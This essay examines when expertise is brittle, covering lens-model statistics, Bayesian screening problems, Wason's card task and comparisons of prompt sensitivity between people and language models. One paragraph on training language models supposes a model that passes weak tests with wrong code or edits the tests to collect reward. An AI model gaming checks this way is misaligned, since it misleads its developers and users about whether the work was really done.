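Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, proposed that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different jobs. Decision researchers had mainly looked at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the material stays put. Kahneman and Klein list the occupations he compared:

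| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Stockbrokers | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Court judges, intelligence analysts | |

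Tasks in the left-hand column tend to have more predictable outcomes and better feedback. A grain inspector's sample also doesn't change during the inspection. Accountants are in this column too. Their trouble with the new tax law is more significant because their task remained as predictable as before, since the law still determined which deductions were allowed.

Nurses, physicians and auditors are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may correctly judge that a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

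Unlike the heart specialist covering a general ward, these people reach the limits of their expertise while doing their own jobs, and neither they nor their employers can easily see where those limits are. Anyone testing such an expert for brittleness therefore needs an earlier score on the same kind of task. If an auditor who is excellent with accounts fails on an unusual fraud, we should first check how well the auditor handles ordinary frauds.

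### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind environments, which give accurate and reliable feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or biased (*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist. Consistent with this, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that human forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with one another.

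Robin Hogarth's most memorable example of a wicked environment, one in which experience teaches wrong intuitions, is a hospital ward in the early 20th century. A physician there often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by touching the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and their illness seemed to confirm his skill at diagnosis.

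In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) recommends that engineers read a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues. The paper separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they have learned, and calls an environment kind if the two match and wicked if they don't. A heart clinic can therefore be kind to a specialist who stays there and wicked to one who moves to a general ward, even if all the feedback in the clinic was accurate. This mismatch is very close to what AI researchers mean when they say that a case is outside the training distribution.

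### Tetlock's political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in an unpredictable field. Over nearly 20 years, he collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. The Journal of Accountancy repeats the popular summary that the experts did no better than dart-throwing monkeys.

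In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins writes that the experts in Tetlock's book forecast badly, but other people did worse, and simple algorithms did better than both. He also takes the book to show that forecasting was not completely pointless.

Tetlock also compared specialists with "dilettantes", his term for professionals forecasting outside their own field. According to a summary of the book by the investment research site CXO Advisory, the two groups did about equally well, and the experts beat undergraduates. By the formula for the relative drop, these forecasters lost almost none of their advantage over an untrained person when they left their speciality.

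The political experts therefore look far less brittle than the chess players who lost 200 rating points outside their own opening. But unlike the chess players, who had special knowledge that helped them win, the political experts knew little that improved their forecasts even in their own field. A loss near zero can mean that a skill carries over well or that there was little specialised skill to lose. Some individuals did seem to have a skill that carried over, since those who forecast well in their own field also tended to do so outside it.

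Kahneman and Klein blame the environment for the experts' poor results. They argue that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Their example is that the 20th century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

This is convincing about forecasts over decades but too pessimistic about politics in general. If simple algorithms beat the experts, events must have had some regularity, even if only that things usually stay the same. CXO Advisory notes that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and that experts did so more than dilettantes. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that his later research on "superforecasters" suggests forecasting talent can be found and developed. Most of the questions in that research concerned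 the next year or so, where skill can help more.

### The lens model

Psychologists use Egon Brunswik's lens model to estimate how much of a poor result is due to the expert and how much to the environment. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Pathologists judged the severity of the disease from slides of patients' tissue, and the researcher compared their judgements with how long the patients lived.

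The features of each slide are the cues. The researcher fits two formulas, each of which multiplies the cues by weights and adds them up. One predicts how long the patient actually lived, and the other predicts what the pathologist will say. The lens-model equation then divides the pathologist's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation:

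- r is achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the actual outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the formula that imitates them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the expert weighs the cues much as the world does.
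- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the expert makes good use of something the formulas miss, such as a cue that the researcher did not record.

The equation follows from splitting each outcome and each judgement into a part that its formula predicts and a leftover. The leftovers are uncorrelated with the cues, so the predicted part of one cannot correlate with the leftover of the other. That leaves two correlations, one between the predicted parts and one between the leftovers. If outcomes and judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the standard deviations of the leftovers are the two square roots in the equation.

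Take an expert who weighs the cues well and consistently, with G and Rs both at 0.9, and who has no extra information, so that C is 0. Only the predictability of the environment differs between these two cases:

predictable environment: r = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

unpredictable environment: r = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

The same expert looks impressive in one job and nearly useless in the other. The equation describes only how well judgements match outcomes. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by modelling how people reach their judgements.

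### What hundreds of lens-model tasks show

Kaufmann and colleagues collected studies in which judges had no feedback during the task, on the grounds that many professionals get little. A physician may never learn whether a diagnosis was right because the patient doesn't come back. The experts' achievement varied enormously:

| Judges | What they tried to predict | Achievement (r) |
|---|---|---|
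| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising sales of *Time* magazine | .75 |
| 20 teachers | Young children's later reading comprehension | .56 |
| 43 bank loan officers | Which companies went bankrupt | .51 |
| 9 nuclear medicine physicians | Serious coronary artery disease | .47 |
| 16 agency managers | Success of life insurance salesmen | .13 |
| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | .12 |
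| 18 psychologists and case managers | Violence by prison inmates | −.01 |
| 3 pathologists | Survival with Hodgkin's disease | about 0 |

These studies are small, and we can't tell from achievement alone why a score is low. The security analysts probably faced an unpredictable market, while the pathologists may have had useful cues but weighed them badly.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, assembled the components for 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80 and C at 0.05. They estimated that replacing the judges with formulas that imitated them would have raised achievement to 0.64, which extends Goldberg's result well beyond psychiatry. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks and reaches similar general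 conclusions.

Achievement on a task correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) and consistency (0.52) than with predictability (0.40). People also matched the environment about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. Poor expert performance therefore shouldn't always be blamed on an unpredictable environment. However, 208 of the 259 tasks came from laboratories, where the experimenter often decides how predictable the task will be, so the collection may understate how much predictability varies between real professions.

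Experts' average achievement was 0.49 and novices' was 0.56, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups mostly judged different tasks, however, and the experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts. In a typical lens-model task, the researcher also supplies a short list of cues, which leaves out much of what a firefighter or nurse has learned to notice.

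The results on feedback are harder to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgement helped them learn. Information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome, did help. This is probably because a good judgement in an uncertain task often turns out wrong, so a single outcome teaches very little. People in the learning studies made about 100 practice judgements on average, far fewer than an experienced nurse makes over years of work.

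### Separating a brittle expert from an unpredictable world

Suppose that an expert's achievement falls from 0.73 to 0.24 after some change in the task. The lens model allows at least two very different explanations:

| | Before the change | The world becomes less predictable | The expert's weights stop fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability (Re) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Matching (G) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
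| Consistency (Rs) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Achievement (r) | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Achievement ÷ predictability | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

An expert's achievement can fall because the world has become less predictable or because the weights the expert gives the cues no longer fit, and an experimenter who recorded only achievement could not tell which had happened. In the first case, the expert judges as well as before, and nobody relying on those cues could do much better. Only the second case is brittleness, because the cues still contain the answer and the expert misreads them.

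A fair test therefore has to establish that the task is still predictable after the change. In chess, a program can find the best move, and in accounting, the text of the new law determines the right answer. For a forecaster or a physician, the experimenter would have to fit a new formula to cases from after the change and see how well it predicts other such cases, because the old formula may be as outdated as the expert's knowledge. Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm should replace human judgement only where changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

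The effects of an unpredictable environment cannot always be separated from the expert's own inconsistency. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people were less consistent where the environment was less predictable. An expert in a suddenly chaotic market may start changing methods from day to day, and that inconsistency would then cause part of the drop in performance. If the new formula also fails, the world may be unpredictable, or the experimenter may have left out an important cue.

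### Checkable answers in AI training

Feedback matters for language models too. After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The model generates many answers to a problem, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

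This works best where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a calculation with the correct number or running code on test cases. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, partly in this way on mathematics and programming problems. No program can reliably check whether an essay is good or career advice is wise, so for such tasks developers mostly rely on ratings by people or other models, which are slower to collect or easier to manipulate.

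Recent results in chess and medicine suggest that having checkable answers predicts reliability less well for models than for Shanteau's professions. A very simple program can check whether a chess move is legal, but GPT-5 still made some illegal moves when the pieces stood on random squares. The paired medical cases each had a correct diagnosis on file, but GPT-5 was misled by about half of the traps.

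Developers can train a model on a task whose answers can be checked, but they may not have done so. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to train GPT-5 on chessboards with the pieces scattered at random. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of practice therefore seems to apply to models too. The crew at the skyscraper fire also lacked practice with the kind of fire they faced.

We can't tell from these results how much checkability matters, because they include no uncheckable tasks for comparison. A direct test would use one set of tasks that a program can check and another that it can't, with both sets equally difficult and equally common in the training text. Researchers would then compare a model's scores on each set before and after training by reward. Without these controls, a model's strength in programming might reflect the amount of code in its training text rather than the checkability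 of the tasks.

The parallel with human experts is also weak in other ways. An outcome can be easy to check but hard to predict, as with an election. Models can learn from much cruder feedback than people can, because a developer can have a model attempt far more problems than the hundred or so in a typical lens-model study. And much of a language model's ability comes from its earlier training on text, where each prediction of the next fragment can be checked against the actual one. A model can therefore write a decent essay even though no program can grade one, whereas people can't learn surgery just by reading.

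A closer counterpart to the typhoid physician is a model trained on programming problems with unreliable test cases. If the tests are too easy, training will reward code that passes them but is still wrong. If the model can edit the tests, it may earn the reward without solving the problem at all. Its code would later fail on other inputs, and users would probably call the model brittle, although it had never learned to solve the problem.

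## The same problem in a different format

People can have a skill and still fail to use it when a problem comes in an unfamiliar format. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, illustrate this with Roman numerals. Most adults can do long division with ordinary digits but few could do it with Roman numerals, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't divide.

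Roman numerals make division harder because the usual method relies on lining up digits in columns. Printing the same division problem in a different typeface doesn't change the work, so someone who solved it in one typeface but not the other would be brittle in a much less excusable way. Before calling a person or a model brittle, we therefore need to know whether the new format changed the work.

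### A positive mammogram in percentages and in counts

The best-known example is a question about breast screening. Suppose 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. It divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

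(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

Most people guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. The physicians probably confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is 80%, with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

The same problem is much easier in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. That makes 103 women with a positive test, of whom 8 have cancer:

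8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies, because a doctor could collect them just by keeping track of patients. The counts already reflect how rare the disease is, so the doctor wouldn't need to remember that separately.

Both formats give the same answer, but a solver given percentages has to multiply twice, subtract, add and divide. A solver given counts only has to add and divide whole numbers, because whoever prepared the counts has already done the other three steps.

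### How many people solve each version

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems of this kind. They wrote four versions of each problem and gave every student two of them, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method.

The four versions used either percentages or counts, and gave either the usual three figures or only the two needed for the final division. In the mammogram problem, those two are the proportion of women who test positive (10.3%, or 103 in 1,000) and the proportion who have cancer and test positive (0.8%, or 8 in 1,000).

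| | Three figures given | Two figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Counts | 46% correct | 50% correct |

The number of steps can't fully explain these results. Students given 10.3% and 0.8% needed only one division, but 28% of them solved the problem, compared with 46% of students given three counts, who also needed an addition. The counts must also have helped students see which number to divide by which.

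Psychologists disagree about why counts are easier to reason with than percentages. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes two accounts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage favour the first, that human minds evolved to learn from counted events and handle percentages poorly because percentages are a recent invention. The second is that counts make it obvious that one group is part of another, as the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 who tested positive.

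A second experiment shows that mentioning groups of people is not enough to make the problems easier. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote some problems with percentages of a group ("1% of women") and others with the probability for one person ("the probability is 1%"), which leaves the calculation the same. Fifteen students did about equally well with both, producing 60 correct solutions out of 540 with group percentages and 66 out of 540 with single-person probabilities. A change that reduced the calculation made a large difference.

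### Physicians and screening tests

Physicians have the same trouble as students. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf what a positive result meant on each of four diagnostic tests. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies. They did better with frequencies on all four tests (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

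One of these tests looked for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of colon cancer. When 24 experienced physicians were given the information as probabilities, their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. The right answer was about 5%. Another 24 physicians saw the same information as natural frequencies, and 16 of them got the right answer.

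Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found five studies in which health professionals or students made more accurate estimates with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the averages from a large meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), and these are much lower than the early results:

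| People tested | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, 1995 | 16% | 46% |
| German physicians, 1998 | 10% | 46% |
| Average of the 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Regensburg students, 2018 | 20% | 36% |

The physicians' scores fell from 46% to 10% when the format changed, but the students scored about the same as the physicians in each format. The physicians don't seem to have had any special skill at these problems, so the drop isn't good evidence that their expertise is brittle.

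This comparison draws on two studies that used different problems, but Hefter and colleagues compared the groups directly. They gave eight screening problems, stated in percentages, to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology or medicine. The physicians got an average of about 23% right and the students about 17%, calculated from the published error rates for each problem. The difference on the main score, which also accounted for participants' confidence, was not statistically significant. A study with only 30 physicians could easily miss a small advantage, and the psychology students had probably taken courses in statistics.

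The evidence on clinical experience is mixed. In Hefter and colleagues' study, specialists and senior physicians scored better than resident physicians, but the study included only 19 specialists and senior physicians and 11 residents. The systematic review cites two studies that found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In another study, 29% of newly qualified doctors gave accurate estimates, compared with 15% of more experienced ones.

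Physicians can learn to change the format themselves. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out from probabilities what a positive mammogram meant. After they were trained to turn probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% did. A change of notation would hardly have helped so many of them if they couldn't reason about screening tests at all.

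### Turning the counts back into percentages

About three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis failed even when the problem used counts. To see how people go wrong, Weber and colleagues asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write down their calculations. Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in counts.

In about half of the problems with counts (49%), the students turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. They did the reverse in only 18% of the problems with percentages. How they calculated mattered much more than the format they received:

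| Format of the problem | Format of the calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues attribute this to an Einstellung effect from years of solving such problems with probabilities in German schools. Some students may also have thought counts weren't proper mathematics.

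The students chose their own method, so the better mathematicians might have preferred counts. Weber and colleagues partly answer this objection. The 42 students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for the other students, but they used counts no more often. Mathematical ability therefore doesn't explain who chose counts, at least between these two groups.

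Ability does seem to affect who benefits from natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that the format mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Students who are weaker with numbers may not know what to do with the 8 and the 95 either.

### Card puzzles and retold stories

Some changes of format alter a problem's story but not its logic. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

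The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule doesn't forbid a consonant with an even number. Most people turn over the A alone, or the A and the 4.

Now suppose you are checking four customers in a bar where only people over 18 may drink beer. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 25 and one is 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The logic is the same, with beer in place of the vowel and being over 18 in place of the even number.

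People who solve the bar version and fail the card version look brittle, since both require the same two checks. However, the bar version may be easier for a good reason. People already know what underage drinking is, so they can look for offenders without working out what the rule implies. The task is also slightly different, since in the card version people judge whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they are given the rule and look for anyone who breaks it.

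A retelling can also make a puzzle harder to keep in mind. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) retold the puzzle as stories about monsters holding globes, with rules that matched the original, and people took many times as long to solve some versions. The shortest solution had the same number of moves, but the new rules were harder to learn and remember, which makes more work for someone solving the puzzle in their head.

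Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, review experiments in which people learn to solve one problem and then try a second with the same underlying structure. They usually succeed if the two problems have nearly identical stories, such as one car overtaking another, but usually fail if the stories differ.

In a famous pair of problems, a general captures a fortress by dividing the army and attacking from many sides at once. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. Like the general, the doctor can divide the force, sending weaker rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour.

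Chi and VanLehn think people fail mainly because they never understood the first problem deeply. In one experiment, people read two stories with this solution and wrote down what the stories had in common. Of those who gave a good description, 91% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 30% of those who gave a poor one. Some of this gap may be due to ability, since people who are good at spotting the common idea are probably also good at solving the tumour problem.

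These students had only just encountered the problem. Chi and VanLehn assume that experts, unlike novices, can see that two problems share a structure, and they propose that experts do this by noticing how the details of a problem interact. They call this proposal speculative, but it fits the bridge experiment, in which changes to the look of the game impaired novices more than experts.

### Market sums, wildfires and moral dilemmas

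People with long practice at a skill can still depend on the format they practised in. Banerjee and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) studied children who work in Indian markets. The children worked out prices and change in their heads as they sold goods, but had trouble with similar or simpler arithmetic when it was presented like a school exercise. Children who went to school and had never worked in a market showed the opposite pattern.

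The result is strong because the schoolchildren showed the opposite pattern, finding the school problems easier. The market children's trouble therefore can't be put down to school problems being harder, which might have seemed the reason if they had been tested alone. Bilalić and colleagues used the same logic when they gave two groups of chess specialists positions from each other's openings.

The two formats may also call for different methods. A child selling 12 kilos of potatoes at 35 rupees a kilo can add 350 for ten kilos and 70 for two to get 420. The school method is to write 35 under 12 and multiply column by column. A child who knows only one of these methods would struggle in the other setting, for much the same reason we would struggle with Roman numerals.

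Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) found a similar dependence in professionals. They asked experienced fire commanders to predict how simulated wildfires would spread. Fire tends to spread downwind and uphill, which can be opposite directions. The commanders predicted one outcome when a fire was described as a wildfire to bring under control, and another when the same fire was described as a back burn, which crews light on purpose to remove fuel from a wildfire's path.

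This comes closer to brittleness in an expert than anything in the screening studies, because the commanders were working in their own field and the wind and slope were the same. But the description may have been relevant to them. Crews choose when to light a back burn, and would presumably avoid strong winds. A commander who has mostly seen back burns in light winds would have learned to pay more attention to the slope. That habit works well on real back burns and fails only when an experimenter describes a fire in strong wind as a back burn.

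The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which professional philosophers read several moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. This change should matter even less, but the philosophers' judgements of a dilemma depended partly on which one they had read before it. The order affected them no less than it affected people without their training.

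Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, so we can't say that the philosophers performed worse in one order than in the other. But the order influenced them, and they probably wouldn't defend it as a reason for their answers. In their defence, someone who has just condemned one sacrifice may feel bound to condemn the next to be consistent, and a philosopher may feel this more strongly than most.

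### The same rewording for people and language models

Researchers often call language models brittle because small changes to a prompt, the text a user gives the model, can change the answer. Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on the wording of a question and the order of its options, but the criticism of models depends on the assumption that people would give the same answer either way.

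*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested this assumption by giving people and models the same reworded instructions. The people rated how offensive a text was or chose the emotion it expressed. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variations. Some variations, such as a typing error or a different order of labels, should not have affected the answers, while others, such as new labels or a request to be careful, plausibly should have.

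Ten people answered each version of the instruction for each text, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. They were American crowd workers, not experts in language or emotion. The five models, which anyone can download, were LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered each version 100 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

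Li and colleagues then compared the spread of answers to each variation with the spread of answers to the basic instruction. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups choose every label equally often and grows as their choices differ. If p and q are the shares of the two groups that choose a label, and m is the average of p and q, the formula is:

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log(p / m) + ½ × sum of q × log(q / m)

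Each sum runs over all the labels.

The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. People therefore appear more brittle, though Li and colleagues think the small groups of people probably raised the human figure. Small groups differ a good deal by chance. Suppose half of all people would call a text offensive. If two groups of ten read exactly the same instruction, the shares who call it offensive will typically differ by about 22 percentage points. For two sets of 100 answers, the typical difference is about 7 points.

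The variation between instructions is more informative. The standard deviation of the divergence was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. People's answers differed from the baseline by about the same amount whatever the change, as we would expect if most of the difference were due to chance. The models' answers differed very little after some changes and a great deal after others.

Part of this contrast comes from how Li and colleagues chose the instructions. They had already tested a longer list on the models, and they picked six of the nine variations because these had affected the models the most, the least or moderately. A set chosen this way will tend to show a wide spread for models. If they had chosen the variations by their effects on people, people might have looked more erratic.

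### Which changes moved people

Li and colleagues also tested whether each change shifted people's answers by more than chance would explain:

| Change to the instruction | Rating offensiveness | Choosing an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of labels | Shifted (both sets tested) | Shifted |
| Labels in another order | Shifted (reversed) | No clear shift (shuffled) |
| Typing error in a label | No clear shift | Shifted |
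| Labels in capitals | No clear shift | No clear shift |
| Definitions added | Shifted | No clear shift |
| Request for a confidence score | Shifted | No clear shift |
| Request to be careful | No clear shift | Shifted |

Unsurprisingly, changing the labels changed the answers of both people and models. Some of this effect is unavoidable. If an instruction adds a grade between "slightly offensive" and "moderately offensive", some people will choose it, so their answers will differ from those of people who never had the option. Changing the labels is closer to asking a different question than to asking the same question in another format.

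Typing errors and reversed labels are better tests, because neither should affect how offensive a text is. Li and colleagues conclude that these changed models' answers more than people's. Reversing the labels still shifted people's ratings of offensiveness, and one typing error shifted their choice of emotion. The request to be careful affected people much more than it affected the models.

Some of the shifts in people's ratings may be false positives. The statistical test assumed that answers to different texts were independent, but each person rated about 20 texts. A few people who take offence easily could push up the ratings of many texts, which would look like an effect of the instruction they happened to receive.

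People may also look steadier than they are, because Li and colleagues asked participants to read the instruction before every text but couldn't make sure they did. Someone who stops reading it after the third text won't be affected by a typing error in the instruction for the fourth, whereas a model processes the whole instruction every time.

### When an answer ought to change

Ignoring an instruction can also be a failure. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave people and models instructions that were either irrelevant to the task or deliberately misleading. Both did well despite the irrelevant instructions, apparently by guessing what the task was. People followed the misleading instructions faithfully, but models did not.

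On a measure like Li and colleagues', the models would have looked steadier than the people here because their answers changed less. But low divergence is good only if the new wording means the same as the old. The misleading instruction meant something different, so the answers should have changed.

In an older comparison using survey-style questions, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found commercial models sensitive to changes in wording that barely affected people, according to Li and colleagues. Along with the results on typing errors and label order, this suggests that details that shouldn't matter affected the models of 2023 and 2024 more than they affected people.

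We can't assume that the same is true of the leading models of 2026. The five models that Li and colleagues tested had all come out by the end of 2024, and most were small even then. The largest, LLaMA-3.3-70B, was also the steadiest on all four tasks. If steadiness increases with size, much larger models should be steadier still, but five models are too few to establish that it does.

The comparison is also a limited test of brittleness, because people are known to disagree on the tasks Li and colleagues chose. "The dog ran towards me" could express joy or fear, so a model that switches from one to the other has not necessarily got worse. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on more objective tasks. The screening problem would suit this because it has one right answer, and an experimenter could reverse the order of the figures or misspell "mammogram" without changing the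 calculation. Half the participants should be physicians, since nobody in Li and colleagues' study was tested as an expert.

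## Do experts notice when they have left their field?

The physicians who put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80% overestimated it by a factor of about ten. The mistake would have been less dangerous if they had doubted their answer, because they could have looked up the method or asked a colleague. Critics of the early expert systems assumed that human experts notice when a problem is beyond their expertise.

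Experts need at least three abilities to notice that they have left their field. A heart specialist who sees a patient with chest pain on a general ward, for example, has to judge how likely a diagnosis is to be right, how good they are at each branch of medicine, and which branch the case belongs to. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. The specialist may know that they are weak on skin disease but not notice that this case is outside their field, because the pain comes from shingles, which can hurt for days before the rash appears.

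### Calibration in numbers

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A person who claims to be 80% sure of each of 50 answers is well calibrated if about 40 of them are right.

Good calibration isn't enough to show which answers to doubt. Imagine three doctors who each diagnose 100 patients and get 75 of them right:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
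|---|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 75% sure, 75% right | 90% sure, 90% right | 95% sure, 90% right |
| Less confident half | 75% sure, 75% right | 60% sure, 60% right | 85% sure, 60% right |
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0325 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1875 | 0.1650 | 0.1975 |

The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into three parts:

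Brier score = calibration error − resolution + (share right × share wrong)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level of confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share right, so it is high when confident answers are right much more often than hesitant ones. The last part is the overall share right times the share wrong, which is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for all three doctors.

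Doctor A is perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help a colleague who has time to recheck only half the cases choose which ones. Doctor C is overconfident and has the worst score, yet rechecking the 50 diagnoses C is less sure of would catch 20 of the 25 mistakes, as many as with Doctor B. A colleague who knows Doctor C well could learn to adjust for the overconfidence.

### Odd cases and faulty intuitions

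Kahneman and Klein repeat the saying that true experts "know when they don't know", and add that nonexperts certainly do not. So the saying can't help people check their own judgement, because a real expert and a deluded one may feel equally sure. It is also close to circular, since we can always decide afterwards that anyone who was confidently wrong was not a true expert.

They make a more useful distinction between noticing something odd in the world and noticing something wrong with one's own thinking. Experts can be good at noticing oddities in the world. Some physicians, for instance, know the familiar diseases well enough to realise that a patient's symptoms fit none of them, and start a deliberate search for the cause.

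People are bad at telling a correct intuition from a faulty one, and Kahneman and Klein think this is true of experts too. Both kinds of intuition come to mind in the same way, with nothing to mark where they came from. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. For example, three reports that repeat the same rumour all agree, and can make someone very sure of something false.

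If this is right, experts should notice that they have left their field when a case looks strange, but not when it looks ordinary. Shingles without a rash can look like an ordinary heart problem. The chess players who missed the shorter checkmate also had nothing strange to notice, because the smothered mate they found did win the game.

Learning how accurate their judgments are overall may not change how sure experts feel about a particular case. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

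### How hard chess experts thought the problem was

Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 chess experts both solutions to the smothered-mate problem, then asked them what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one when both were available.

| Players | Predicted to find it | Actually found it |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 86% | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Masters | 74% | 18% (2 of 11) |
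| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% (0 of 11) |

One of the 12 told the researchers to find a harder problem, because "No Master would miss" the shorter win.

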